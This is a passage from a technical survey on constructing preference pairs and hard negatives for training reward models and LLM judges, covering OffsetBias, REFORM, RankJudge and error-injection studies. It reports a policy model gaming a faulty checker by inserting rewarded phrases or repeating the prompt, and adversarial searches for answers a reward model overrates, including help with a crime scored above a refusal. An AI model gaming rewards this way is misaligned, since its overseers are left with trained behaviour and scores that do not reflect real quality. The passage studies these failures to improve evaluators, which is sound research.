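Language models are not very good at writing bad answers on request. For one part of LLMBar, Zeng and colleagues asked GPT-4 for answers that looked good but were unhelpful or incorrect. Most were either correct or obviously wrong, and only 47 pairs made it into the benchmark.

*Atla Selene Mini* (2025), which describes a model that evaluates other models' answers, reports a similar problem. Its training pairs came from prompting a model to argue for the right verdict and then for a wrong one. The text didn't match the verdict it was supposed to support in 23.7% of the arguments for a wrong verdict, compared with 0.8% of those for the right one.

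Chang, Mao and Qi (2026), in *PADMÉ*, compared constructed labels with human judgments of customer-service agents, which are language models that talk to a user and operate tools. The same model attempted each task twice under contrasting prompts, which asked for two different levels of quality (good, ok or bad) in either friendliness, clarity or task success. Three people read each of 150 pairs of attempts, and the majority agreed with the constructed label in 110 pairs (73.3%).

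The share of real ties could be higher than the 26.7% of pairs where people disagreed with the label, because people who have to choose between two equally good answers will agree with the label about half the time by chance. If ties caused all of the disagreement, about 53% of the pairs would be ties. Some of the disagreement probably has other causes, such as reversed labels or readers' mistakes.

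### OffsetBias: a pipeline with checks

In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) built a training set to correct evaluators that prefer long, detailed or authoritative-looking answers even when those answers are wrong. They checked the rejected responses in several ways. They first asked GPT-4 for wrong answers that would exploit a particular bias, but couldn't get the difficulty they wanted, and asking for particular errors worked better.

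The pipeline has six steps:

1. The researchers took instructions from four public datasets.
2. For the off-topic pairs, GPT-4 wrote a similar but different instruction, using a prompt adapted from LLMBar. GPT-4 then judged whether the two instructions asked the same thing, and the researchers dropped those that did.
3. GPT-3.5 or the original dataset supplied the chosen response. GPT-4 answered the altered instruction, and its answer became the rejected response.
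4. For the erroneous pairs, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote an answer with one of five faults: a wrong fact, an incomplete reply, irrelevant material, a missing necessary part or a drift away from the instruction. The dataset's own answer became the chosen response.
5. GPT-4 read each faulty answer and judged whether it was correct. If it was, the researchers dropped the pair.
6. Two evaluators judged every remaining pair. One was GPT-3.5, and the other was a Llama-3-8B judge trained on about 268,000 existing preference examples. The researchers dropped a pair as too easy if both evaluators got it right.

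The checks and the difficulty filter removed about 60% of the pairs and left 8,504, of which 3,062 are off-topic and 5,442 erroneous.

For the erroneous pairs, the generator's prompt contains the instruction and a worked example but not the chosen response, so the method is not quite error injection and the two answers share little text. In one pair, the user asks how to create an online store. The rejected response gives sensible advice about platforms and payments, but begins with the claim that the owner needs a physical shop.

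The checks leave some gaps. Step 2 compares only the instructions, not the answers. "How do I soft-boil an egg?" and "How do I soft-boil and peel an egg?" are different questions, but an answer to the second also answers the first.

The larger gap is that nothing checks the chosen response. Many are reference answers from older datasets. Those in Alpaca, for example, come from text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released before ChatGPT. If a reference answer is bad, good evaluators will prefer the rejected response, and step 6 will keep the pair because it looks difficult.

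### Reversing the usual provenance cue

GPT-4 wrote 7,460 of the 8,504 rejected responses (88%), while the chosen responses came from a mix of mostly weaker sources. Park and colleagues note that in most training sets for judges, by contrast, GPT-4 wrote most of the preferred answers, which also tend to be longer. They deliberately made the rejected responses longer instead. In one off-topic pair, the chosen response just lists ten ways to save energy, while the rejected response explains ten ways to save water in a sentence or two each.

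On its own, this dataset could teach an evaluator to reject anything that looks like GPT-4's writing. Park and colleagues warn about this and intend the dataset only as a supplement to other preference data. It made up about a tenth of the pairs they used to train their judge. Each OffsetBias pair still contains cues about which model wrote which answer. These cues are meant to cancel out across the whole training set, which works only if the proportions are about right.

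### What the pairs taught a reward model

To test the dataset on a reward model, Park and colleagues started with an existing one, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM. They trained a second model on 71,500 examples from the first model's training data plus the OffsetBias pairs, then merged the weights of the two models. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

| Reward model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
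|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| Merged with the OffsetBias model | 97.2 | 80.7 | 89.0 | 90.6 | 89.8 |

Most of the improvement is in Chat Hard, where half of the pairs use altered instructions, as the off-topic pairs do. This overlap is a weaker explanation for the gain in Reasoning. But merging two models can by itself improve a reward model, and this comparison doesn't separate that effect from the effect of the new pairs.

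The loss in Chat is about 8 of 358 pairs. In this category, the longer, more polished answer is often better, so an evaluator that has learned not to rely on polish may do slightly worse.

Park and colleagues also wrote or collected 80 test pairs, each aimed at one bias. On the 17 pairs with a long wrong answer, the reward model's score rose from 7 correct to 14. On the 12 pairs where the wrong answer states a familiar fact instead of doing what the user asked, its score fell from 11 to 7. These samples are small, but the results suggest that correcting one bias can make another worse.

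### What each kind of pair contributed

The researchers also trained Llama-3-8B as a judge, with and without each kind of pair. The first row below shows the judge trained only on existing preferences. Their ablation doesn't include this judge, so its scores here are averages of its published scores on the parts of each benchmark, weighted by size. HHH Alignment tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The MT-Bench column combines agreement with human votes and with GPT-4's verdicts.

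| Training data | LLMBar | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing preferences only | 69.1 | 84.6 | 76.2 |
| With off-topic pairs | 77.6 | 83.3 | 77.1 |
| With erroneous pairs | 67.2 | 88.5 | 80.1 |
| With both | 81.4 | 88.7 | 80.5 |

Leaving out the off-topic pairs lowers the LLMBar score from 81.4 to 67.2 and hardly changes the scores on the other two benchmarks. Adding only the off-topic pairs raises the LLMBar score but has little effect on the others. The erroneous pairs add about 4 points on each of the other two benchmarks but, without the off-topic pairs, add nothing on LLMBar.

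This fits the earlier analysis, which suggested that altered instructions mainly teach an evaluator to check whether an answer addresses the question. Park and colleagues give a similar explanation and note that their off-topic method resembles the one used to build part of LLMBar.

On the LLMBar pairs in which GPT-4 wrote a bad answer on request, training on the full dataset raised the judge's accuracy only from 59.6% to 60.6%, or one more correct verdict out of 94. This is surprising because the erroneous pairs in the dataset should have prepared the judge for such cases. Perhaps the LLMBar pairs Zeng and colleagues kept after filtering contain subtler mistakes than those in the training set.

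The judge's agreement with human votes on MT-Bench rose from 73.7% to 77.9%, even though GPT-4 is the strongest of the six models compared. This is evidence that the judge didn't simply learn to reject GPT-4's style, which should have lowered its agreement. It doesn't rule out a weaker bias against that style, since the other nine-tenths of the training pairs work against such a bias.

### Keeping a judge's correct verdicts or its errors

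OffsetBias discards pairs that evaluators already judge correctly, because a model would learn little from them. Many other developers keep only those pairs, since a judge's agreement is some evidence that the label is right. *Self-Taught Evaluators* uses a lax version of this filter, which requires one right verdict out of 15. Lin and colleagues use a strict version for their image judge, which requires the right verdict with the answers shown in both orders.

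The choice greatly affects how many bad labels remain. Suppose 10% of the pairs are really ties, and a judge agrees with the label on 85% of the valid pairs and 50% of the ties. Out of 1,000 pairs, the judge agrees on 765 valid pairs and 50 ties, and disagrees on 135 valid pairs and 50 ties.

| Filter | Pairs kept out of 1,000 | Ties among them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10.0% |
| Keep the pairs the judge gets right | 815 | 6.1% |
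| Keep the pairs the judge gets wrong | 185 | 27.0% |
| Remove 80 of the 100 ties, then keep the pairs the judge gets wrong | 145 | 6.9% |

Keeping the pairs the judge gets wrong nearly triples the share of ties. A better judge raises that share further, because it makes fewer mistakes on valid pairs but still has to guess on ties. If the judge were right on 95% of the valid pairs, ties would make up 53% of its errors.

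Backwards labels are a bigger problem than ties. If 10% of the labels were backwards instead, and the judge agreed with only 15% of those, backwards labels would make up 1.9% of the pairs where the judge agreed with the label and 38.6% of the pairs where it disagreed.

The last row of the table shows why the order of the steps in OffsetBias matters. OffsetBias checks the instruction and the error before it filters by difficulty, so many ties should already be gone by then. The row is optimistic, though, because it assumes that the first check removes no valid pairs. OffsetBias discards a pair only if both of its evaluators judge it correctly, which is a little more lenient than the filter in the table.

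### Evidence from people and from training

Chang and colleagues had two small language models judge each pair in turn and discarded the pair if either verdict differed from the constructed label. People agreed with the label on 84.6% of the 104 pairs that passed both checks, compared with 73.3% of the original 150.

People agreed with the label in only 14 of the 36 pairs that the first judge rejected. A developer who had kept all 36 as hard negatives would have trained an evaluator on mostly wrong labels. Rejecting them removed 22 bad pairs but also lost 14 good ones, and 18 bad pairs remained.

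The second judge helped very little. It rejected ten more pairs, but people agreed with the label in eight of them. An additional judge is useful only if it catches mistakes the first one misses.

When the judges rejected a pair, Chang and colleagues had the agent try the same task again, up to twice. The retries raised the total from 770 pairs to 1,000. People checked only pairs from the first attempt, so nobody knows how accurate the other 230 labels are. They may be less accurate, because they come from tasks where the prompts had already failed to produce a clear difference.

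Tang, Liu and colleagues found more evidence that bad labels collect among difficult pairs. Their benchmark generator, *RankJudge* (2026), produces pairs of conversations about a document, with one flaw in one turn of the worse conversation. A verifier model knows the intended flaw and checks three things:

- The plan for the two conversations is coherent.
- The conversations follow the plan, with the flaw only where it belongs.
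- The document supports every factual claim outside the flawed turn.

Of 1,200 pairs, 821 passed. This verification covers the better conversation too, which OffsetBias doesn't do for its chosen responses.

Tang and colleagues then had 21 LLM judges evaluate the pairs. To succeed, a judge had to pick the better conversation and identify the flawed turn and the kind of flaw. The researchers dropped pairs on which every judge succeeded or every judge failed, leaving 703. They rated the difficulty of these with the Bradley–Terry formula, counting each judge's failure as a win for the pair. They read a random 120 of the 703 and found 17 with a wrong or ambiguous label, mostly among the hardest, so they left the hardest 5% out of the final benchmark.

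They also fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model separately on each of three bands of difficulty, using the same number of pairs each time. The model trained on pairs from the easiest 60% scored more than twice as high as the one trained on pairs from the hardest 20%. Bad labels could explain this, but a small model might also learn little from very hard pairs that are labelled correctly. The researchers tested on the pairs they had found to be clean, which were easier on average, and this may have favoured training on easy pairs.

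A developer can also use both filters in sequence, with a different model for each. *R3* (2025) describes this for training examples with a known correct score. The researchers first discarded examples for which a model predicted the wrong score, which reduced about 20,000 examples to 14,000. A mislabeled example can survive this filter only if the model makes the same mistake. They then discarded the examples that a smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, got right five times out of five, which left about 4,000.

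### Searching for answers that the reward model misjudges

Filtering can only select from answers that a generator has already written. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, search for misjudged answers while writing them. Their method, REFORM, makes a difficult rejected response in four steps:

1. They train a language model on preference data with the labels reversed, so that it tends to write bad answers.
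2. At each point in the answer, this model proposes its five most likely next tokens.
3. The search picks the token with the highest value of r(x, text so far) + α · log p(token), where r is the reward model's score, p is the probability under the reversed model and α sets how much fluency counts.
4. They keep the finished answer only if the reward model scores it above the chosen response.

The reversed model is meant to guarantee that the answer is bad, while the search raises the answer's score from the reward model. Step 3 is an approximation because it uses the reward model to score unfinished answers, and the researchers trained that model to score complete ones.

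REFORM also makes chosen responses that the reward model underrates. It does this by searching for low-scoring responses, using tokens proposed by a model trained on the original labels. Generated answers appear as both chosen and rejected responses in the new pairs, so an evaluator can't get the label right just by recognising generated text.

In one example, a user asks how to attack a financial institution and profit from the panic. Both answers in the original dataset describe ways to do it, and the reward model scores them 3.28 and 2.08. REFORM's new chosen response is a refusal full of odd capitals and misspellings. It scores −1.21, so the reward model scores fluent help with a crime higher than a clumsy refusal. The original pair also shows that a chosen response can be bad even when people label the data.

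Pathmanathan and Huang used Mistral 7B and two safety datasets. They applied the search to the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which the reward model separates most confidently, because earlier work had found that such pairs strongly influence training. They then trained a new reward model from scratch on the old and new pairs.

| | Anthropic HH | PKU Beavertails |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs before | 42,537 | 73,907 |
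| Training pairs after | 46,790 | 81,297 |
| Accuracy on ordinary test pairs before | 63.28% | 68.75% |
| Accuracy on ordinary test pairs after | 62.69% | 67.01% |

With 512 test pairs from each dataset, the losses in accuracy amount to 3 and 9 pairs. But the new model was less affected, on average, when another language model altered the preferred answers by padding them or by repeating, misspelling or capitalising their harmful words. Its accuracy fell less than the original model's overall, although it did slightly worse with capitalised words.

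Each training set grew by 10%, which is two new pairs for every pair in the selected 5%. This suggests that step 4 removed nothing, which is puzzling because the researchers acknowledge that the search doesn't always find a misjudged rejected response. They may have repeated the search until it succeeded, or the sizes may describe the data before filtering.

This kind of search is also harder to justify for rejected responses than for chosen ones. Random changes, or prompts listing attributes to vary, found misjudged rejected responses about as well as REFORM did. REFORM's clear advantage was in finding good answers that the reward model underrated. When the search considered ten or more tokens at a time, it found more misjudged rejected responses, but they were less readable.

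The model had to be retrained from scratch. When Pathmanathan and Huang fine-tuned the existing Beavertails model on only the new pairs, its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 68.75% to 51.51%, barely better than guessing. Adding a penalty for changes to the model's internal representations raised this only to 52.32%. Like the OffsetBias pairs, the new pairs are useful only alongside ordinary ones.

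*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes a similar method without a reversed model. The rejected response is one that the current reward model scores above an ordinary answer, but that has high uncertainty on a measure based on two reward models. The researchers treat high uncertainty as a sign that the answer is strange and probably poor. They added about 1,000 such pairs and retrained, and after two rounds their search for such responses no longer succeeded. The label is less reliable than REFORM's, because an unusual answer can have high uncertainty and still be good.

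### Matching the filter to the pairs

Keeping only a judge's correct verdicts suits open-ended instructions, where nobody has confirmed the labels independently. It also suits LLM judges that learn from written reasoning, because the developer needs judgments with the right verdict to train them on. The drawback is that the judge trains on fewer examples of its own mistakes. If the judge and the method of constructing pairs share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, the filter will also keep the wrong labels that bias produces.

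Keeping the errors makes sense when the label has been confirmed by something other than a judge, such as an answer key, a program that counts sentences or a person who reads both answers. Zeng and colleagues could safely keep pairs that ChatGPT usually got wrong because they then read every one. For a large training set that nobody reads, the sequence in *R3* and mixing a few hard pairs into ordinary data are both reasonable compromises.

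The choice of filter also affects which judges score well on a benchmark. On the Neighbor part of LLMBar, GPT-3.5 scored 20.1% in Park and colleagues' tests, partly because Zeng and colleagues had selected pairs that ChatGPT had misjudged. A model that helps to make the pairs may instead gain an advantage. GPT-5.5 wrote and verified the pairs in RankJudge and ranked second among the 21 judges. When Tang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write the pairs instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third, while the order of the other 19 barely changed.

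## Whether the evaluator learns quality or the traces of the method

Even when every label is right, an evaluator may learn to recognise quality, perturbation artifacts or both. Mathematical analysis of the training loss shows what a perfectly trained evaluator would reward, and experiments, many on related kinds of model, give some idea of what real evaluators learn.

### The score that fits the pairs best

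A short derivation shows that the log-ratio reward Blank and colleagues used for two writers also applies to one model under two inputs. Suppose a developer draws each chosen response to instruction x from a distribution p₊(y | x) and each rejected response, independently, from p₋(y | x). For contrasting prompts, p₊ and p₋ are the distributions of the generator's answers under the good prompt and the bad one.

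Now take a pair, remove the label and call the answers a and b. The pair could have arisen in two ways. Either a is the chosen response and b the rejected one, which has probability p₊(a | x) · p₋(b | x), or the reverse is true, which has probability p₊(b | x) · p₋(a | x). The chance that a is the chosen one is the first product divided by the sum of both. Dividing top and bottom by the first product gives

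P(a is chosen) = σ( ln[p₊(a | x) / p₋(a | x)] − ln[p₊(b | x) / p₋(b | x)] ).

This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula. The training loss is smallest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, so the best-fitting reward is

r(x, y) = ln[ p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x) ] + c(x).

The term c(x) can be any number that depends only on the instruction, because it cancels out when the model compares two responses. The formula has no term for quality. Any feature raises the reward if it is more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones, and lowers it if it is less common.

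Changing the loss function would probably not help. *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization* (Gao and Zhou, 2012) studies learning from pairs to rank positive examples above negative ones. It proves that a wide class of losses, including the one used for reward models, leads to the best possible ranking given enough data. That ranking orders examples by their probability of being positive, which here is the same as ordering them by p₊/p₋.

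Some researchers want a reward based on distinguishing real examples from a generator's output. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) trains a classifier to do this and uses its log odds as the reward. This makes sense when the aim is to imitate the examples closely. But the paper warns that the classifier may rely on artifacts unrelated to the properties of interest, and it restricts the classifier to features from a pretrained model.

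*On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (2025) also treats the reward as a ratio between the distribution of chosen responses and that of a reference model. It uses the rejected responses in place of the reference model's output. That is reasonable when the rejected responses are ordinary answers, but less so when a developer has made them bad on purpose.

The formula describes a perfect fit, so it doesn't determine what a real model learns. If the chosen and rejected responses never overlap, the ratio is infinite and many scoring rules fit the data equally well. In that case, the model will probably learn the easiest one.

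### A harmless trait with a large penalty

Suppose that some harmless trait, such as opening with a rhetorical question, occurs in 40% of rejected responses and 5% of chosen ones. In 1,000 independently drawn pairs, it would be distributed like this:

| Where the trait occurs | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Only in the rejected response | 380 |
| Only in the chosen response | 30 |
| In both | 20 |
| In neither | 570 |

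An evaluator that only looks for this trait gets 380 pairs right and 30 wrong, and guesses on the other 590, for an accuracy of 67.5%.

This bias produces a large penalty for the trait. An answer with the trait scores ln(0.05/0.40) = −2.08 and an answer without it scores ln(0.95/0.60) = 0.46, a gap of 2.54 points. When two answers are equally good and only one has the trait, the evaluator gives the other a 93% chance of being better. A system that always keeps the higher-scoring answer will reject the one with the trait every time.

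The penalty for a real fault depends on how well the evaluator can detect it. Suppose the evaluator detects a fault in half of the rejected responses and falsely detects one in a tenth of the chosen responses. By the same calculation, the penalty for an apparent fault is 2.20 points, less than the penalty for the harmless trait. If the fault and the trait occur independently within each group, a sound answer with the trait scores lower than a visibly faulty answer without it.

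This happens even though the fault is the better predictor overall, with 70% accuracy. The trait gets more weight because so few chosen responses have it.

If the evaluator detected 90% of the faults and wrongly flagged only 2% of the chosen responses, the penalty for a fault would be 6.1 points and the trait would matter much less. Harmless traits therefore do the most damage when the faults are hard to detect, and those are the faults that hard negatives are meant to teach evaluators about.

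When a developer uses the reward to train an answering model, the effect of a trait also depends on whether it marks chosen or rejected responses. If it marks rejected responses, the model can gain reward only by avoiding it, so a model that rarely used it has little to gain. If the trait were instead in 40% of chosen responses and 5% of rejected ones, a model that never used it could gain 2.54 points per answer by always using it. The replies that began with "Thank you" or "Sorry" in the RLCD experiments are an example of this second case.

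*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tests what happens when a faulty checker rewards a particular phrase while a model learns to add chains of decimals. When the checker rewarded "to the result", a common phrase that tends to appear in correct solutions, the model began to write "add X to the result" at every addition, but its answers stayed correct. When the checker rewarded "reason step by", which tends to appear in wrong solutions, the model began repeating the prompt instead of answering. Rewarding "Let me verify", a rarer phrase that also tends to appear in wrong solutions, did no visible harm. The damage from a biased evaluator therefore depends partly on how the answering model already writes.

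### When the rejected response is an edit

The derivation assumes that the developer draws the two responses independently. Error injection breaks this assumption, because the rejected response is a copy of one particular chosen response. Write q(b | a) for the probability that the edit turns answer a into answer b. Leaving out x, the odds that a is the original are

p₊(a) · q(b | a) to p₊(b) · q(a | b).

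In general, no reward model can reproduce these odds, because it scores each answer separately and q depends on both answers jointly.

Suppose a program edits cooking times by changing five minutes to six, six to seven and seven to five. A judge that compares both answers using the rule can label every pair correctly. A reward model would have to score five above six, six above seven and seven above five, which is impossible. If the original answers give the three times equally often, the best-fitting scores are equal. If most of the originals say six minutes, the best-fitting scores change even though the rule doesn't. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves more generally that when Bradley–Terry scores can't reproduce a set of preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on which answers the training pairs contain.

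The formula becomes simple again if an edit is equally likely in both directions, as when a program replaces a digit with a random one. The two q terms are then equal and cancel, leaving

r(x, y) = ln p₊(y | x) + c(x).

This reward is the log-probability of the answer under the distribution that produced the chosen responses. It is better in one way than the reward for altered instructions, which can give right and wrong cooking times the same score. If the generator gives six minutes in 30% of its answers and twelve in 3%, these edits train the evaluator to prefer six minutes by odds of ten to one.

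The evaluator has learned only what the generator usually outputs. If, for example, the generator usually gives the wrong time and nobody checks the chosen responses, the evaluator learns to prefer the wrong time. A correct but unusual answer can also score lower than a common mistake. Keeping only chosen responses that match an answer key fixes the first problem, but correct answers that the generator rarely gives can still score lower than common mistakes.

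LLM judges read both answers together, so they don't have to score each one separately. This flexibility also lets them detect signs of editing that show up only in a side-by-side comparison.

### The traces each method is likely to leave

For each of the three methods, the table lists the likely traces, the evidence researchers have reported, and what remains an inference.

| Method | Likely traces | Observed | Inferred |
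|---|---|---|---|
| Altered instruction | The topic and wording fit the instruction less well | OffsetBias's off-topic pairs improved a judge on LLMBar, which tests for the same mismatch, and had little effect elsewhere | Evaluators match words instead of checking what the user wants |
| Contrasting prompts | Exaggerated faults, phrases copied from the prompt, stock politeness | Several papers print examples, and RLCD's assistant learned to open with "Thank you" or "Sorry" | These traces are common enough to shape what reward models learn |
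| Error injection | Steps that contradict the text around them, and words the generator would rarely choose there | Models that recognise injected errors can miss natural ones | The models react to contradictions or unlikely words instead of to the error itself |

Failing to match the instruction is a real fault in an answer, so it isn't strictly an artifact. But contrasting prompts often leave traces that are visible without reading the instruction.

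Injected errors leave smaller traces, but the traces are at the error itself. When a generator makes a natural error, it has often assigned the wrong words a fairly high probability. An injected error puts a word where the generator would usually have written something else. Most evaluators start out as language models trained to predict the next word, so an unlikely word should be an easy cue for them.

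Researchers found similar problems in language data well before people used language models to make preference pairs. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan and colleagues studied datasets in which people read a sentence and then wrote others that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. A simple classifier given only the written sentence, without the original, labelled 67% of one dataset correctly and 53% of another, compared with about a third for guessing. One clue was that people often used words like "nobody" and "no" when writing contradictions.

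Developers had been training detectors of false statements on summaries with simple artificial errors. In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) found that these errors did not resemble the ones that summarising models made on some datasets, and that detectors trained on detailed human labels performed better.

### Recognising injected errors but missing natural ones

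Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) compared injected and natural errors much more closely in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They wanted small language models to notice and correct their own mistakes while solving a problem. They used three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, gemma-3 and Llama-3.2 families, and had them multiply four-digit numbers and solve four-by-four Sudoku puzzles.

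The researchers trained two versions of each model for each task. One learned only from correct worked solutions. The other learned from a set in which a fifth of the solutions contained one to four injected errors, each followed by the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. The researchers excluded the wrong steps from the training loss so that the model would learn to react to errors without learning to make them.

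The multiplication errors are based on a reading of the mistakes two trained models made. Half of the errors injected into addition steps are wrong carries, and the rest change one or two digits or shift the result slightly. For Sudoku, half of the errors are illegal moves and half are moves that the puzzle doesn't yet force.

They then checked how well the injected multiplication errors covered the natural ones. They collected 100 faulty solutions from the first version of each model and had their program generate 10,000 errors at the point where each solution first went wrong. The generated errors included the exact natural error in 95.3% of cases for Qwen2.5, 99.0% for gemma-3 and 96.0% for Llama-3.2.

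The recognition test used solutions cut off just after the first error, which the second version of the model then continued. An error counted as recognised if the model next wrote that it had made a mistake. Some solutions contained injected errors, and others contained natural errors by the first version of the same model.

| Model and task | Injected errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
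|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| gemma-3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Of the six combinations, only Qwen2.5 on multiplication showed no steep fall in recognition. Even there, the share of errors that the model went on to correct fell from 99% to 40%. In a quarter of the cases where it failed to correct a natural error, it repeated the original mistake.

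The training also did little to improve the final answers. Accuracy rose by less than 5 points on multiplication. On Sudoku, it rose by about 10 points for Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 and not at all for gemma-3.

The fall for gemma-3 on multiplication is the strongest result, because the program could produce almost every error that gemma-3 made, but training still didn't prepare the model for them. The fall for Qwen2.5 on Sudoku is larger but harder to interpret, because Wu and colleagues measured coverage only for multiplication, and their program may rarely produce some kinds of natural Sudoku errors.

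A program puts errors in randomly chosen steps, while a model makes them at steps it finds difficult and writes results it considers likely. A model that recognises the program's errors but not those of another version of itself may have learned to react to unlikely numbers. Another explanation is that a model can't check a calculation it can't do, whatever examples it trains on.

The evidence is mixed. Qwen2.5 recognised more natural errors on multiplication than on any other task, and it was already right 92% of the time on multiplication after training on correct solutions alone. This fits the second explanation. But checking a Sudoku move is much easier than finding one, so a model that can't check its own calculations should have had less trouble with Sudoku. Wu and colleagues do not settle on a mechanism.

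If the models learned to react to unlikely text, a reward model trained on injected errors would probably miss natural ones too. If they instead lacked the ability to check solutions, a reward model much stronger than the generator might still catch natural errors. The experiment can't show which would happen, because it tested self-correction in small models, not reward models. The models never compared two answers, and they had to write a set sentence in the middle of a solution.

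Wu and colleagues also tried having language models insert more realistic errors. The models often wrote that they were making a mistake, or made errors that looked implausible. Developers have had the same problems with contrasting prompts.

### Treating every change as a mistake

Training an evaluator only on harmful edits does not teach it that some edits are harmless. In *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) found this problem in CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. CLIP's score is somewhat like a reward model's, with the image in place of the instruction and the caption in place of the answer.

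Ordinary CLIP often misses small changes to a caption, so other researchers had trained versions of it on captions with one word or phrase replaced or two swapped. Kamath and colleagues tested whether these versions had learned what the changes mean. They took each correct caption and an edit that made it wrong, then added a second edit that kept the original meaning. The table shows the scores for one image of brown grass.

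| Caption | Original CLIP | Trained on harmful edits | Trained on both kinds of edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown grass | 0.236 | 0.152 | 0.240 |
| Blue grass | 0.240 | 0.143 | 0.231 |
| Chestnut grass | 0.249 | 0.134 | 0.241 |

Training on harmful edits taught the model to score "brown" above "blue". But the model gave the lowest score to "chestnut", which is also correct. On a test with only the first two captions, this model would look like a clear improvement on the original.

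Kamath and colleagues built 56,191 such sets of three captions. A model succeeds on a set if it scores both correct captions above the wrong one. People got 99% right. Adding the third caption lowered the original CLIP's performance by 12.9%, and that of the versions trained on harmful edits by up to 38.7%. Some drop is expected, because a model that guesses succeeds half the time with two captions and a third of the time with three. But the original CLIP was scored the same way, so this doesn't explain why some retrained versions lost so much more.

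Training on both kinds of edit fixed much of this, but only for the types of change included in the training. A model trained only on harmless swaps improved on swaps but not on replacements, and vice versa. A developer building preference pairs could use harmless edits to make neutral pairs, but these would probably have to cover every kind of change that the developer uses to create errors.

This is probably the clearest evidence that a scoring model can treat "edited" as "worse". CLIP is much smaller than most current reward models and encodes much less information about language, so a modern reward model might generalise better from the same kind of training data. It could already represent chestnut as a shade of brown before this training, even if the training pairs gave it no reason to use that information.

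### Search models that learn to spot generated text

Search engines use a model that measures how similar a query is to each document. Training it requires relevant documents and irrelevant ones that look relevant. The irrelevant ones play the same role as hard negatives in preference data. Developers usually find them in the document collection, but a language model can also write them.

In *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two sources. For each query, they took 15 irrelevant documents that a keyword search had ranked highly. They also gave a language model the query and a relevant document and had it write three more misleading documents. The table shows how well the trained models ranked documents on four benchmarks, with higher scores being better. CausalNeg is the researchers' own method.

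| Irrelevant documents used in training | mMARCO-zh | HotpotQA | NQ | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found in the collection | 68.82 | 55.88 | 77.15 | 56.75 |
| Generated with a plain prompt | 0.00 | 6.82 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Generated with step-by-step reasoning | 34.58 | 11.17 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Found, plus generated with a plain prompt | 69.31 | 55.39 | 74.33 | 53.16 |
| CausalNeg | 71.78 | 57.23 | 78.17 | 59.02 |

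Training failed almost completely when all the irrelevant documents were generated. The model may have learned only to recognise generated text, which was enough in training because every relevant document was real. This would not help it rank the test documents, which are all real. Adding just three generated documents to the 15 real ones made the results worse on three of the four benchmarks.

To look for the cue, Zhang and colleagues first grouped all the texts by similarity. About 24% of the generated documents fell into groups of their own, which didn't happen to queries, relevant documents or irrelevant documents from the collection. The generated documents in these separate groups were more often vague, off topic or full of general background, while the others more often gave a specific wrong fact, such as the wrong person or date.

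The separate groups weren't tied to particular queries. The researchers generated the documents three times for the same 2,000 queries. Of these, 1,085 produced a document in a separate group at least once, but only 281 did so every time. The problem therefore seems to come mostly from chance in the generation, so dropping certain queries wouldn't remove it.

At the start of training, each generated document had 1.34 times as much weight in the loss as a real irrelevant one. Late in training, it had less than one two-hundredth as much, because the model had learned to reject generated documents easily while the real ones stayed difficult.

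Zhang and colleagues report that the generated documents, rather than just becoming useless, kept pushing the model in a direction that had less and less to do with recognising relevant documents. They conclude that the model was learning to identify a document's source. The reported size of this push is puzzling, because in this kind of loss a document's influence should shrink along with its weight. The drop in benchmark scores is better evidence that the generated documents did harm.

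CausalNeg changes both the documents and the training. A language model first lists the requirements that make the relevant document a good result for the query. It then writes a document that breaks exactly one of them, for example by describing events from 2017 when the query asks about 2019, while imitating the style of real documents. This reduced the share of generated documents in separate groups from 24% to 3%.

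The second change adds a term to the training loss. This term spreads the similarity scores of the generated documents over a wide range and keeps the documents' total share of the weight roughly proportional to their number. This makes it harder to tell from the score whether a document is real or generated.

On TriviaQA, adding documents from the plain prompt had lowered the score from 56.75 to 53.16. The score was 57.61 with better documents alone, 57.11 with the extra term alone, and 59.02 with both. Either change alone was enough to recover the loss, but only the combination raised the score more than one point above the original 56.75.

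Better documents don't remove the cue entirely, though. When Zhang and colleagues trained only on documents written with step-by-step reasoning, scores on NQ and TriviaQA were still close to zero.

Preference pairs from a single generator should suffer less from this problem, because knowing which model wrote an answer doesn't help predict its label. But the experiment also shows that adding natural examples doesn't always stop a model from relying on an easy cue.

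### Tests on reward models and other evaluators

A more direct test comes from *RRM* (2024), which describes a method for training reward models to ignore artifacts. The researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to a random 10% of the chosen responses in the training data, then trained one reward model in the usual way and another with their method.

This prefix alone is a weak cue. If it never occurs in rejected responses, it predicts the label with only 55% accuracy. But the formula for the best-fitting reward gives it a very large bonus, which would be 4.7 points even if 0.1% of the rejected responses began with it.

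To test whether the reward models relied on the prefix, the researchers sampled several answers to each prompt from the open model Gemma-2-9b-it. They added the prefix to a random 5% to 50% of these answers and had each reward model pick the best one. The prefix harmed the ordinary reward model's choices more than the other model's. A reward model can therefore learn to rely on a meaningless trait that occurs in only one in ten chosen responses.

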